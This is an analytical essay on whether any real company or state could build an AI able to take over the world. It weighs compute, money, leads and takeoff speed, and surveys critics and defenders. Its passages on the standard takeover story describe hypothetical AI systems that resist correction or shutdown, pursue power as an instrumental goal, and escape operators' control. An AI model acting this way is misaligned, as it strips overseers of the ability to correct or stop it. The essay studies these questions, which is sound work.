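# Who would build an AI able to take over the world? The missing-actor objection and the replies to it

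## What takeover stories claim and what the objection asks of them

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems, or a few people using them, gain control of the world in a way that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. The idea is much older than today's systems. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in 1965 about a machine able to improve its own intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for the danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Two works from 2025 took up the idea again: *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

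Many takeover stories do not say which company or state builds the system, what money and machinery the system has, or how it gains control of anything outside a data centre. Critics who raise the missing-actor objection doubt the stories because they lack a plausible account of these things.

### Builder and taker

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace gives a small-scale takeover story as part of the case she goes on to criticise. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) A company gives an advanced AI system the sole objective of maximising the company's revenue. The company profits for a time, but once the system has gathered enough "influence and wherewithal", it pursues revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. If this went a little further, so that nobody could switch the system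 off or overrule it, it would be a takeover.

The builder is the company, state or group that trains and runs the system, and the taker is whoever ends up in control. In this story the builder is the company and the taker is the system itself, so the company loses along with everyone else. In a different ending, the chief executive and a few colleagues keep command of the system and use it to put themselves beyond the reach of courts and voters. The builder is the same company, but the takers are people. The distinction matters because "who would build an AI to take over the world?" sounds like a question with no sane answer, but Grace's company wanted revenue and never set out to build such an AI.

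The miniature also illustrates the critics' complaint. It uses the words "influence and wherewithal" without explaining how the system gathered influence, from whom, or why nobody stopped it. A story's route is the sequence of steps by which a trained system would gain control over people, institutions and machines, and this story includes almost none of those steps.

A few more terms come up in nearly every argument about the missing steps. Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest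 capability reached so far.

A builder's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next builder. Leads shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals by publication, sale, copying, staff moves or theft. Bostrom calls the kind of lead a takeover would need a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other areas sufficient for complete world domination.

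In takeover stories, an ordinary lead usually becomes decisive through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Without something like this, a short lead gives a builder only a modest advantage. To use invented rates, if some measure of capability doubles every year, a builder six months ahead has about 1.4 times as much as its rival. If the measure doubles every month, the same builder has 64 times as much.

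### The standard story and its blanks

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning at more length. People cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do. Whatever goal the system ends up with, it will probably also adopt instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any other goal. An intelligence explosion then makes it more capable than humans. When people notice that it is not doing what they intended and try to correct it or shut it down, it resists. By then it can foresee their countermeasures, exploit unknown vulnerabilities and manipulate complex systems, so they have almost no chance of regaining control.

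The only builder in this account is "we". It includes no company, government, budget or chips, and nobody with a competing system. The route to takeover relies on the vulnerabilities and the manipulation. This is a philosophers' summary of other people's books, and summaries leave out detail. But it is a recognisable version of the argument people make, and a reader who knew only this version could reasonably ask who would build the AI.

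Much recent writing uses the broader term "loss of control" instead of "takeover". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which AI systems act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. This could happen to a single operator in one afternoon. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records that the literature also distinguishes active loss of control, in which the system works to undermine its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would be sufficient.

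The missing-actor objection is a much stronger challenge to claims about takeover than to claims about loss of control. A system that escapes its operator has a builder by definition and needs no plan for ruling anyone. Lawmakers have acted on loss of control, the broader category. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53, which includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as a systemic risk. None of this shows that a takeover is likely. An escaped system is still several steps from a ruling one, and the objection is about those steps.

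### The objection as an argument

Set out in order, the objection runs like this:

1. A takeover needs a builder able to train the system; a lead that rivals cannot close in time; freedom from interference by owners, governments and competitors; resources to act with; and a route to control over people, institutions and machines.
2. Takeover stories leave one or more of these blank.
3. A story that leaves a necessary step blank deserves little credence.
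4. So takeover stories deserve little credence.

Defenders can dispute the first premise, for instance by arguing that many systems from many builders could take control together. The third premise can be read in two ways, each of which gives a different objection.

On one reading of the objection, a takeover story that doesn't identify the AI's builder may be true, but its teller hasn't given the listener enough reason to believe it. On the other reading, the builder is missing because no real company or state fits the role, as anyone who tried to name one would discover.

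A little probability makes the difference plain. Take one possible builder, and write the chance that its system leads to a takeover as a product of five chances, each conditional on the ones before it:

P = p(builder) × p(lead) × p(freedom) × p(resources) × p(route)

Suppose, for illustration, that a story persuades a reader to put 0.8 on each of the first four factors but does not mention the fifth. The four multiply to about 0.41, so P lies somewhere between 0 and 0.41, and the story does not help the reader narrow that range. The first version of the objection therefore works against someone who claims that takeover is nearly certain. It cannot by itself show that takeover is nearly impossible, because the unknown fifth factor could be large.

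The second version assigns a value to one of the factors. If p(lead) is 0.01 because no developer could ever get far enough ahead, then P cannot be more than 0.01, however good the rest of the story is. This result is much stronger than the first version's and much harder to establish. The formula covers only one builder, and the chance that some builder produces a takeover can be larger than the chance for any one of them. The second version therefore justifies dismissing the risk altogether only if it holds for every company and state that might try, including those that do not exist yet.

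The two versions also call for different answers. A defender can answer the first by supplying the missing steps or by arguing that a forecast can be sound without them. A well-made scenario might be enough, even if the company in it is invented. Pointing to a very rich company does little to answer this version, because it doesn't explain what happens after the training run ends. To answer the second, a defender has to point to real organisations and show that they have, or could get, what the role demands, or else show that the role doesn't have to fall to a single organisation.

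### Who has pressed which part

No critic appears to have put the whole argument in one place. This fits Swoboda and colleagues' finding that scepticism about AI existential risk in general appears mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any scholarly work sets it out rigorously. They reconstructed the three sceptical arguments they took to be the most popular, which they call the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The missing-actor objection is not among them, although the last, judging by its name, is related to people's chances to step in.

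Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, gives the shortest statement of the first version. He told the news agency AFP that he was not that concerned about extinction, at least for now, "because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). In the same interview he said that companies were building systems they did not control very well, and that this carried many risks, if perhaps not literally existential ones. His objection was that nobody had shown him the steps, and he left open that somebody might later do so. He did not claim that no company could fill the role.

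Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, make the same complaint from inside the debate. They write that safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", reasoning from concepts rather than evidence. They find that several well-known accounts, including Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, show that catastrophe is conceivable but give no guidance on what to do about it. They say that in a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, the mechanism by which a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) would do large-scale damage "remains unspecified". They worry partly that a reader of such accounts could conclude that it is safe to wait for clearer signs.

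Dubber and Lazar respond by naming states as the builders and describing much of a mechanism. States have military reasons to field autonomous cyberweapons early. Such weapons threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water, and could retaliate even after an attack had cut off the government that launched them. This is much more specific than "we", but it describes something smaller than takeover. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophic risk by the size of the losses, and they put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. A runaway cyberweapon could cause losses greater than that even if no human or machine controlled anything.

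Optimists leave steps out of their arguments too. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The guests stated 95% of their forecasts explicitly but left unsaid about a third of their causal claims, the kind of claim that makes up a route to takeover. Pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. The figures on unstated premises and claims pool optimists with pessimists and cover every topic in the corpus, and people talking for hours on a podcast are less careful than people writing a book. Still, leaving steps out, the fault raised in the first version of the objection, seems to be a general habit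 of argument, and a critic who marks takeover stories down for it ought to treat reassuring forecasts the same way.

The same study contains a clear example of the second version. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, argued on the podcast that AI breakthroughs spread quickly through the technology industry, which prevents any single actor from gaining a lasting decisive advantage. This argument would hold however detailed a takeover story was. The economist Robin Hanson has long had similar doubts about any single project pulling far ahead. If LeCun is right about the speed of diffusion, p(lead) is small for everyone. But the argument fails if he is wrong about even a few important breakthroughs, so much depends on how long real leads last and what a builder could do with a short one.

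Grace's counterarguments mainly concern the AI's resources. She sets out the basic case in three steps and lists gaps in each: superhuman AI systems are likely to have goals; those goals are likely to be very bad by human standards; and a set of such systems could take control of the future from humans. Against the third step, she argues that humans owe their power mainly to shared knowledge and coordination, and much less to individual cleverness. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant John von Neumann. A system somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore be unlikely to out-invent a whole society. It would do better to sell its work, as people do. But then the buyers get the results and the system's owners probably get the payment, which leaves the system with no fortune and no private technology.

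She adds that the outcome depends on quantities that the basic case does not supply. AI systems that together think slightly better than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems equivalent to a million human civilisations probably could, so the argument needs an estimate of where between the two AI will fall. The case for an intelligence explosion has a similar gap, because feedback loops can run at very different speeds and finding one does not show that it is fast.

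Grace's points are serious, but they make a takeover by the AI system less likely without ruling out one by the people who command it. If the proceeds of AI work go to the owners, the system gains little, but the owners may gain a great deal. Grace also makes clear that her argument is about systems moderately above human level, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, the abilities to which she credits human success.

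Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals, their goals do not match humanity's, and they are far more capable than any individual, yet hardly anyone expects a corporation to end human control of the world. A defender will say that corporations consist of people, or that they are not clever or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument should then have stated those conditions. This is a fair use of the first version of the objection, because the parallel with corporations exposes unstated premises that the argument depends on. She allows that the gaps may be fillable. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

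Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, disputes earlier assumptions in the takeover stories. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) presented his case as the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions behind fears of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do). That description is generous, since Grace's list came out two years earlier. Mueller's article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December, and its subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He finds three connected fallacies in the doom scenarios. The first is the idea that a machine could have general intelligence comparable to a human's. The second is attributing human-like goals and a drive for self-preservation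 to machines, and the third concerns the power that superior calculating intelligence would bring.

If Mueller is right about machine goals, no AI system can take over in the sense the stories intend, so it hardly matters which company builds it. His argument therefore doesn't depend on any claim about budgets, leads or rivals. It applies less to the other ending of Grace's story, in which the chief executive has the goals and the machine only has to be useful.

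The 2025 scenarios help separate two versions of the objection, one that takeover stories are too vague and one that questions whether their steps can happen. *AI 2027* is about as concrete as a takeover story gets, so it should at least partly satisfy a critic who complains only of vagueness. It did not satisfy El Louadi (2025), who questions the steps themselves in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He goes through them one by one and argues that by November 2025 nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resisted correction. Because his argument rests on what had not been observed by that date, it needs checking again with each new generation of systems.

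El Louadi's own list of established harms includes the claim, which he cites from Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, that four firms control 90% of compute. This is awkward for anyone who doubts that a builder exists. If the true figure is close to 90%, the builder is the easiest of the five blanks to fill, and a critic of the second sort will have to find the impossible step elsewhere.

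## Who could train such a system

Meredith Whittaker's claim that four firms control 90% of compute is probably an overestimate, at least if control means owning the chips. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership is still concentrated enough to keep the list of possible builders short if building the system takes a great deal of compute, though a few researchers think it might not.

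### What one very large run takes

Nobody has trained a system able to take over the world, so nobody knows what training one would require, and the largest training run of today's kind has to serve as a substitute. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Larger runs have very probably happened since. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put a record run of mid-2026 at around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers publish little, so outsiders' estimates are rough. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives a figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it labels speculative, and a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

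Suppose a company wants to repeat a run of Grok 4's size in 90 days, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so it needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000 chips.

Together these chips work for about 350 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $0.7 billion.

The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak of an Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit. The 90 days are roughly how long OpenAI trained GPT-4, which took 90 to 100 days according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. The calculation also assumes that nothing breaks down, that the company can rent this many chips at one price, and that the chips work equally efficiently throughout. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority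 of R&D compute spending*, assume instead that ordinary training gets only 15% to 35% of the peak out of a chip and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. With those ranges, the same run would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards its successes, uses the chips even less efficiently.

The final run is also the smaller part of the expense. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese developers, which disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong, are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If the same shares applied here, a $0.7 billion run would imply a total compute budget of roughly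 $3 billion to $7 billion, excluding salaries.

Buying the hardware costs more up front than renting it. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's fleet needed a little over one kilowatt of power capacity for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, 160,000 chips would need about 175 megawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so a site of this size would cost very roughly $6.6 billion. This price is not comparable with the rental price, because the company would still own the site after the 90 days.

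### Who controls the inputs

**Chips.** Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei supply the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI estimates that it has the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips Google designed itself. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

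Chips are also the clearest difference between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that Nvidia cannot legally sell its most capable chips in China. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main domestic alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

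Smuggling finished chips has worked better. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a national total of around two million, compared with about 1.7 million in use by OpenAI alone.

**Electricity.** A 175-megawatt site is no longer unusually large. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre by power, at about 946 megawatts. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site was third with 824. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain.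 Epoch still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that North America accounts for 80% of the power in the giant data centres proposed in 2025, and that developers of the largest projects plan to generate their own power off the grid. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, so electricity is not what it lacks (Council on Foreign Relations, *AI's Economic Winners*, 2026).

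**Money.** After their first-quarter results, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans in July. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud and data-centre companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. These totals are not training budgets, because much of the money buys computing for customers, advertising systems and search. In June, Epoch expected capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would mean they could no longer fund it from income alone.

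Developers without a rich parent company have also raised enormous sums. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The $0.7 billion run in the example equals less than one week of spending at that quarter's rate. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The Council on Foreign Relations warns against reading too much into that gap, since the Chinese government has spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

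Training data is harder to monopolise. Much of it comes from the public internet, and developers increasingly use models to generate more. A latecomer can also train on the answers of another developer's model, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has said MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. Distillation helps a company build its own model, but the company still needs chips to train it.

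China does best on staff. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The leading Western developers are also hiring fast. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts yearly headcount growth at 2.4 times for Anthropic, 2 times for OpenAI and 1.4 times for Google DeepMind. Skilled people can change employers and take their knowledge with them, so a new company with enough money can hire a competent team much more easily than it can obtain 160,000 chips.

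### The candidates in late 2026

Five American developers clearly have everything on the list. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each was using in December 2025. The last column divides the median estimate by 160,000 to show how many runs like the one in the example each developer could do at once if its chips did nothing else and were suitably connected.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Source of the chips | Runs at once |
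|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google | 7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, some rented | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Owns most of them | 4 |

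These are outsiders' estimates, and the ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how much of its fleet goes to its AI laboratory. But even the bottom of the lowest range, 551,000, is more than three times what the example needs. The fleets have grown since, and they are no longer fully separate. SpaceXAI, one of the five, now rents capacity to two rivals, Anthropic and Google, and Epoch AI (2026) lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 from June 2026.

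Microsoft and Amazon come next. Both own huge numbers of chips, have the money to train such a system, and train large models, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* judges their laboratories much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Oracle also owns a large number of chips, but it mainly rents them out.

The Chinese candidates are harder to place, because the evidence for each is of a different kind:

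- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained Doubao-pro with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch rates this estimate as high-precision, and it is a twentieth of the Grok 4 figure.
- Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million on research and development compute in the year before they went public, against OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nevertheless reached, in October 2026, the level on cyber tasks that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.
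- DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). The number matches the example only by accident. DeepSeek means to use them to serve its models to customers and has no current plan to train on them.
- Huawei has its own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)). That is half the number in the example, so the same run would take about six months there if the chips trained as efficiently.
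- Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether this is technically plausible.

So a Chinese company could probably repeat the largest known run of mid-2025, especially if it pooled smuggled and rented chips. Matching the American developers' current runs would be much harder. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a practical tool (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Their aims matter less than it might seem, because the company in Grace's story only wanted revenue.

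Everyone else shares the remaining 18% or so of the compute. The most conspicuous project outside the two countries is the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 has OpenAI and Microsoft as partners there, so the project may extend an American developer's reach more than it creates a new developer. The five largest compute users in Epoch's data are all companies, but a government could fund a project or take one over.

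If the training run required stays the same size, many more companies will be able to afford it in a few years than the handful that can now. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Epoch extrapolated the trend to about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. One company can train many of those models, so the projection doesn't imply 200 developers.

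### Could a small group do it?

All of this assumes that a dangerous system would come from a giant training run. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks it may not. He describes the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, which Yudkowsky and others often discussed a decade or two ago. A small team using very little compute builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent (far beyond human ability) within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes reports that most people who now work on AI safety find this extraordinarily unlikely or think events have already refuted it, but his own view remains much closer to this scenario than theirs.

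Byrnes disagrees with them about method. They expect large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to lead to superintelligence if developers keep scaling and refining them. Byrnes expects the decisive system to use a different kind of algorithm that nobody has found yet, one closer to how the human brain learns. If that algorithm exists and turns out to be efficient, the figures for existing training runs can't be used to estimate its cost. One objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare where the rewards are extreme, but he points to inventions that people could have made many years earlier, such as wheeled suitcases.

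Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered in a comment under the post. He put about 3% on a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents taking a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger, better-resourced group had built powerful AI. He excluded cases in which the other groups were deliberately holding back. He expects compute to drive progress, so that new abilities appear first where there is the most compute, and he expects poor versions of a technology to arrive before good ones. He also thinks the huge investments in AI are evidence against the basement scenario, because they are more likely if progress is gradual. He puts the strength of this evidence at about two to one, which would move somebody who gave the scenario even odds down to about 33%, while somebody who began at 90% would still be at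 about 82%.

Greenblatt's three per cent is a judgement, and he says he would go slightly higher if he gave weight to the people who disagree with him. The estimate also covers a very narrow event, which excludes a team that has 1,000 chips or one that takes six months. But 32 chips at $2 an hour each cost about $560,000 a year, and the example's run needs 5,000 times as many chips. If Byrnes is right about the method and the compute, the possible builders include any well-funded university department, so no list of them could be complete.

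However, one part of his view could be true without the other. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI systems can fully automate AI research, and says that plentiful compute makes such a jump more likely. A large developer could easily invent the new method, or learn of it before its inventors had got far with it. For a small group to build the system, the method has to be new, cheap to run at full strength, and unknown to the large developers for long enough. I find no evidence against the first condition and very little in favour of the other two.

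Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) also arrives at a long list of possible builders, but through a different argument. She observes that large organisations made most of the progress in machine learning at the time, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers published freely, and the large organisations were badly placed to keep software secret from a determined thief. If individuals got much more compute, and if unsafe AGI was much easier to build than safe AGI, a very large number of people might be able to build the unsafe kind before anyone could build the safe kind.

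The Chinese companies partly fit Bergal's argument. Z.ai got close behind the frontier on a small fraction of OpenAI's budget, but it is a listed company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars, not an individual. Such companies also still have to pay for experiments despite copying others. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on final runs, and Epoch AI adds that rich developers can copy poor ones just as well. Bergal's argument is therefore better evidence for dozens of builders in the 2030s than for thousands now. It also describes builders who follow others, so even where it holds, the first builder would probably be a large one.

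### Operators who are not builders

A thief who copies a model's weights can skip the training run. Given enough chips, he can use the model as it is or train it a little further at modest cost, for example to stop it refusing harmful requests. But he does not have the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments behind it, and to make a better version he would need nearly everything the original builder needed.

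Theft therefore adds to the number of people who might misuse a system or lose control of it, but not to the number who could have created it. Whoever takes over need not have trained anything, but someone must have built the system they stole. After the theft, two parties hold the same system, which may weaken whatever advantage it gave. The distinction between stealing a system and being able to create one would start to fail if the stolen model could itself do most of the work of AI research, since its holder would then lack mainly the chips. Time also helps the thief. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

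Developers' own rules suggest that theft by staff is hard to prevent. In 2025, Anthropic changed the security standard it was about to apply to its most capable models. Greenblatt pointed out that the standard no longer required protection against weight theft by employees who already had any access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get such access. Anthropic has since replaced that version of its policy, and the episode is evidence of what one company was ready to promise, not of any actual theft.

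### How far the question has an answer

If the dangerous system is a larger relative of today's models, its builder would most likely be one of five American developers, or less probably Microsoft, Amazon or one of a few Chinese companies. Critics are wrong to say that no real organisation has the chips, power, money and people for frontier training, and a storyteller who calls the builder "we" could easily be more specific.

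The answer depends on how much compute the system needs, which nobody knows. If it needs a thousand times the Grok 4 figure, the final run alone would cost about $700 billion at the example's prices, close to what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Cheaper chips and better methods will lower that cost, but it could still be years before any single company could afford it. If the system needs closer to the amount of compute that would fit in Byrnes's basement, the present list leaves out most of the people who could train it.

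A record of training frontier models also does not show that a company can build an AI able to take over the world. The best models of late 2026 still fall short of much lower standards. Kelly Hong tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from her institute's work, and none of the six met the institute's standard for an employee (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises the result). A critic can accept that every company on the list trains frontier models and still ask what any of them would have to discover to make its next model far more dangerous.

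## Whether one builder could get far enough ahead

Several companies can train frontier models, so each has rivals who will probably reach the same capability a little later. One builder's system, or the builder's owners, could take over only while the rivals and their systems were too far behind to stop it. How long the lead has to be depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

### Lead and takeoff

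Bostrom discusses this question in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is enough depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts a week, a lead of a few months is more than enough, since the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will be going through it at once, and a lead of a few months will matter much less.

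A project can also win from a small lead if takeoff accelerates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system becomes ten times as capable in six months, ten times again in the next three months, then again in six weeks, and again in three weeks. A second project follows the same path three months later. When the leader completes its first tenfold gain, it is about three times as capable as the follower. When it completes its fourth, it is about 180 times as capable, with the follower still three months behind.

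Bostrom lists other factors that affect the gap, including how easily ideas spread and whether governments regulate or seize the gains. He also thinks an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely to use it than a group of people would. *The polarity problem*, a later draft on whether one AI system or many would end up in control, also starts by comparing how fast the first system gains power with how soon the next one arrives.

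The comparison itself is hard to dispute, but people disagree about the speed of takeoff. One critic of Bostrom's book finds his reasons for expecting a fast takeoff circular, because they hold only if some important part of the process is already fast.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contributed a dissent to Grace's summary. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team would only have to beat the world's militaries, which are a small part of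 the economy. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than those militaries.

Budgets have grown since then, and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 comes to an annual rate of about $40 billion. A 250-fold rise from there gives the same $10 trillion worth of work as a 10,000-fold rise from $1 billion. That is still an enormous jump in productivity, but the leading companies have already achieved a good part of the increase Christiano described by spending more.

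### Hanson's case against a single winner

Robin Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects it all over the world, not inside one project. In a 2023 essay he wrote that a runaway project would need an advance that arrives in one very large piece, improves a very wide range of abilities, and stays secret inside the project for a long time. He considers each of these rare and the combination much rarer.

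How much rarer depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. If each holds for one advance in ten and they are independent, one advance in a thousand meets all of them. But a reader of the essay pointed out that a method by which AI improved AI would probably be both large and broad. If half of the large advances are also broad, one in 200 meets all the conditions. These rates are only illustrations. Hanson put the chance of the whole scenario at much less than one per cent. That scenario also requires the system to become an agent, its goals to change radically as it grows, and its owners not to notice, so his figure isn't an estimate of the chance of a decisive lead alone.

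His evidence for the first condition is research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, a Google DeepMind program that used no human knowledge of how to play the board game Go well and soon played better than the versions that had used it. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

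Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Their distribution among papers looks almost the same in most academic fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If progress in machine learning came in unusually large pieces, its citations should be unusually concentrated, and Hanson expected that they were not. He conceded that citations might instead follow a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same distribution however uneven its progress. Another difficulty is that small steps can add up to a sudden result. Many improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and none of them produced a nuclear explosion by itself, but the finished bomb exploded with the force of about 22,000 tons of TNT.

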